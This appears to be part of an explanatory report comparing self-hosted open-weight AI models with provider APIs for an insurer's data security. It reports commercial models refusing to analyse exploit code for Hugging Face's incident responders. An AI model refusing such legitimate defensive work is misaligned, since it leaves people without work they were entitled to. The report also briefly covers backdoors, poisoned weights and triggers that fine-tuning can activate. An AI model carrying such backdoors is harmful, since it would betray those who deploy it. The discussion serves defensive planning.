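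In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that customers of frontier AI companies have to reveal proprietary knowledge on top of the money they pay (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). OpenAI and Anthropic reply that they do not train on enterprise data. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers zero retention, which would remove most of what a thief could find at the provider, but customers can't confirm that their data has been deleted.

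Rob Gregory, security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, told Forlini that the risk of a model training on company data is unacceptable, but he described bringing a model in house as "trading control for responsibility". The two figures above for neglected servers, 5% and $124,000, show how expensive that trade can become.

Self-hosting does not avoid every official restriction on Chinese AI. Most cover the apps and hosted services, but the US Department of Energy extended its restriction in August 2025 to downloaded model files on its own systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Running Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Privately in a UK Organisation*.

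Self-hosted versions also stay fixed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts it as a benefit that providers can't change or withdraw a model a company already holds. The insurer's test results from last month therefore still apply, provided the engine and settings haven't changed. But the model also keeps its faults. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* (2026) points out that no vendor stands ready to patch a downloaded model. AvePoint sells software for governing AI agents, but its point is fair for faults in the weights.

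The third argument is that a company can inspect open weights. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announces an alliance with NVIDIA and others that aims to give defenders more visibility and control. A company with access to the weights can run more backdoor tests, but even a perfect test could save only the $2,000 in the backdoor row of the insurer's table.

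The response to Hugging Face's July intrusion is a more convincing case for self-hosting than any of these arguments. The company's responders wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 attack events, but the commercial models they tried refused to process the exploit code, a problem that a spending cap and a good contract would not have solved. According to AvePoint, the team then did the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2, run locally, which kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

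### The case for an API

A large provider can spread the cost of a specialist security team over all its customers, which the insurer can't do. Forlini notes that running open models takes more technical expertise, and AvePoint lists central, automatic patching as an advantage of closed models. If the insurer self-hosts, it needs someone to watch for flaws in the software that runs its model and respond to them, even on weekends.

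Palo Alto Networks adds that companies that self-host models skip the validation cloud providers build into their systems, though it concedes that this validation is "not bulletproof". An API customer has no model files to vet but still needs to check any gateway it runs.

According to AISI, only a closed model's developer can monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear and withdraw the model altogether. These powers protect the public from dangerous users more than they protect an insurer from a thief. Monitoring can also reduce the customer's privacy, because a provider that looks for abuse usually has to keep prompts for a while. Forlini reports that many companies reacted angrily when Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its strongest models in June.

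Relying on specialists also concentrates the risk. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan writes that three providers handle roughly 88% of production API use among US enterprises. A breach at one of them could expose thousands of companies at once, and such a valuable target attracts more skilled attackers than an insurer's server does. The provider's defences may be strong enough to offset this, but customers have little public evidence either way, so the 0.5% in the insurer's table is very uncertain.

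### What official bodies recommend

The US agencies CISA and the NSA, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, have all issued guidance, but none of them recommends self-hosting over an API or the reverse. Their guidance differs mainly in which part of the problem it covers.

CISA published a guide to open-source software for federal agencies in July 2026. The guide calls open-source software in general "no more or less risky than other software", as quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. CISA is warier of AI, because an open licence doesn't oblige the maker to reveal how it trained the model. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) explains that an agency without access to the training data and process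 should treat the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and apply stricter controls. All sixteen open releases Mozilla listed would fall into that category. The insurer doesn't have to follow CISA's advice, but the reasoning applies to it too.

The Australian Signals Directorate's (2025) guidance on AI supply chains, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, covers both self-hosting and APIs. Agencies from eight countries signed it, including the NSA and the UK's NCSC. For downloaded models, they recommend formats that can't run code, checks on hashes and signatures, and a registry of approved versions. For outside services, they recommend contracts that restrict training on the customer's data, grant audit rights and set continuity requirements.

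The agencies suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because this can disrupt malware hidden in the weights and some kinds of poisoning. But researchers have built models in which each of those steps switches on harmful behaviour, so a company that follows the advice should test the model again afterwards.

The same guidance refers readers to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2025 edition lists supply-chain weaknesses and poisoned data or models as separate risks, along with "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs. Excessive agency matters as much for API customers as for those who self-host, and the remedy is to limit what the model can do, as with the insurer's narrow lookup and mail services.

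All four bodies would benefit from better records. CISA and its G7 partners released a proposed list of minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of what a system contains. The list has seven groups of entries, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties, according to TechInformed. The G7 (2026) text creates no new requirements, so makers can ignore it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that several OWASP groups are exploring tools to produce these inventories. If makers start to publish them, the insurer could fill in the empty provenance row of its download record.

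The NCSC's newest advice is to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. It gave this advice on 1 December, just after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Patching within hours conflicts with the insurer's precaution of waiting a day before installing security fixes in case a release is malicious. The insurer can do both if it patches anything the internet can reach within hours and waits a day to patch the isolated model server. A company that can't isolate its model server has to risk either an attack on an unpatched flaw or a malicious release, which is a good reason for it to use an API.

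Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reported in June that the NCSC had also advised organisations to assume intruders are already inside. In the formula, that means working on t and D as well as p.

### Which arrangement suits which use

Self-hosting makes sense when a law or contract forbids sending the data outside the company, when hosted models refuse legitimate work, or when the company has to reproduce an old decision with exactly the same model. It also requires named people who will patch the server and watch its logs, including at weekends. A company that can't name them should probably not self-host a model that handles customer records, even if one of these reasons applies.

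An API is the better choice for a small company without such people, for work that needs the strongest model available, and for data whose exposure would be embarrassing but not ruinous. The company should test its spending cap before it starts using the API. Without a cap, the insurer's API total more than doubles.

Renting open weights from a cloud host is a middle option between self-hosting and using a developer's API. It suits a company that objects to a developer's terms but does not want to run servers, if it is willing to trust the host instead.

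Many companies already mix arrangements. *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* (Falconer, 2026) cites a finding by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 37% of enterprises used at least five models in their live systems, some of them open and some closed. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of traffic through the software company Vercel's gateway rose from 7% last December to 56% in August. It also finds that companies are matching models to tasks without abandoning frontier models. One of Morgan's customers, a fintech company, moved most of its engineering work to open models, kept frontier models for hard problems and cut its token costs by 30%.

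These companies mostly divide the work by difficulty or price, but for security the insurer should divide it by how sensitive the data is. If the claims assistant stays on the insurer's server and the other department sends only marketing copy to an API, a breach at the provider might cost $50,000. At a 0.5% chance, that adds $250 a year to the expected loss, and the capped key adds another $250. If the department sends claims instead, the provider row rises back towards $10,000.

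A mixed arrangement can also lose its benefits if both models share a gateway, because that would put the provider's keys next to the claims traffic. The insurer should keep the two paths separate and plan for the local model failing. AvePoint recommends a tested fallback for every critical use. For the claims assistant, that should be a second local model or a provider the insurer has already approved for medical claims. Otherwise, an engineer rushing to restore service may connect the assistant to an unapproved API.
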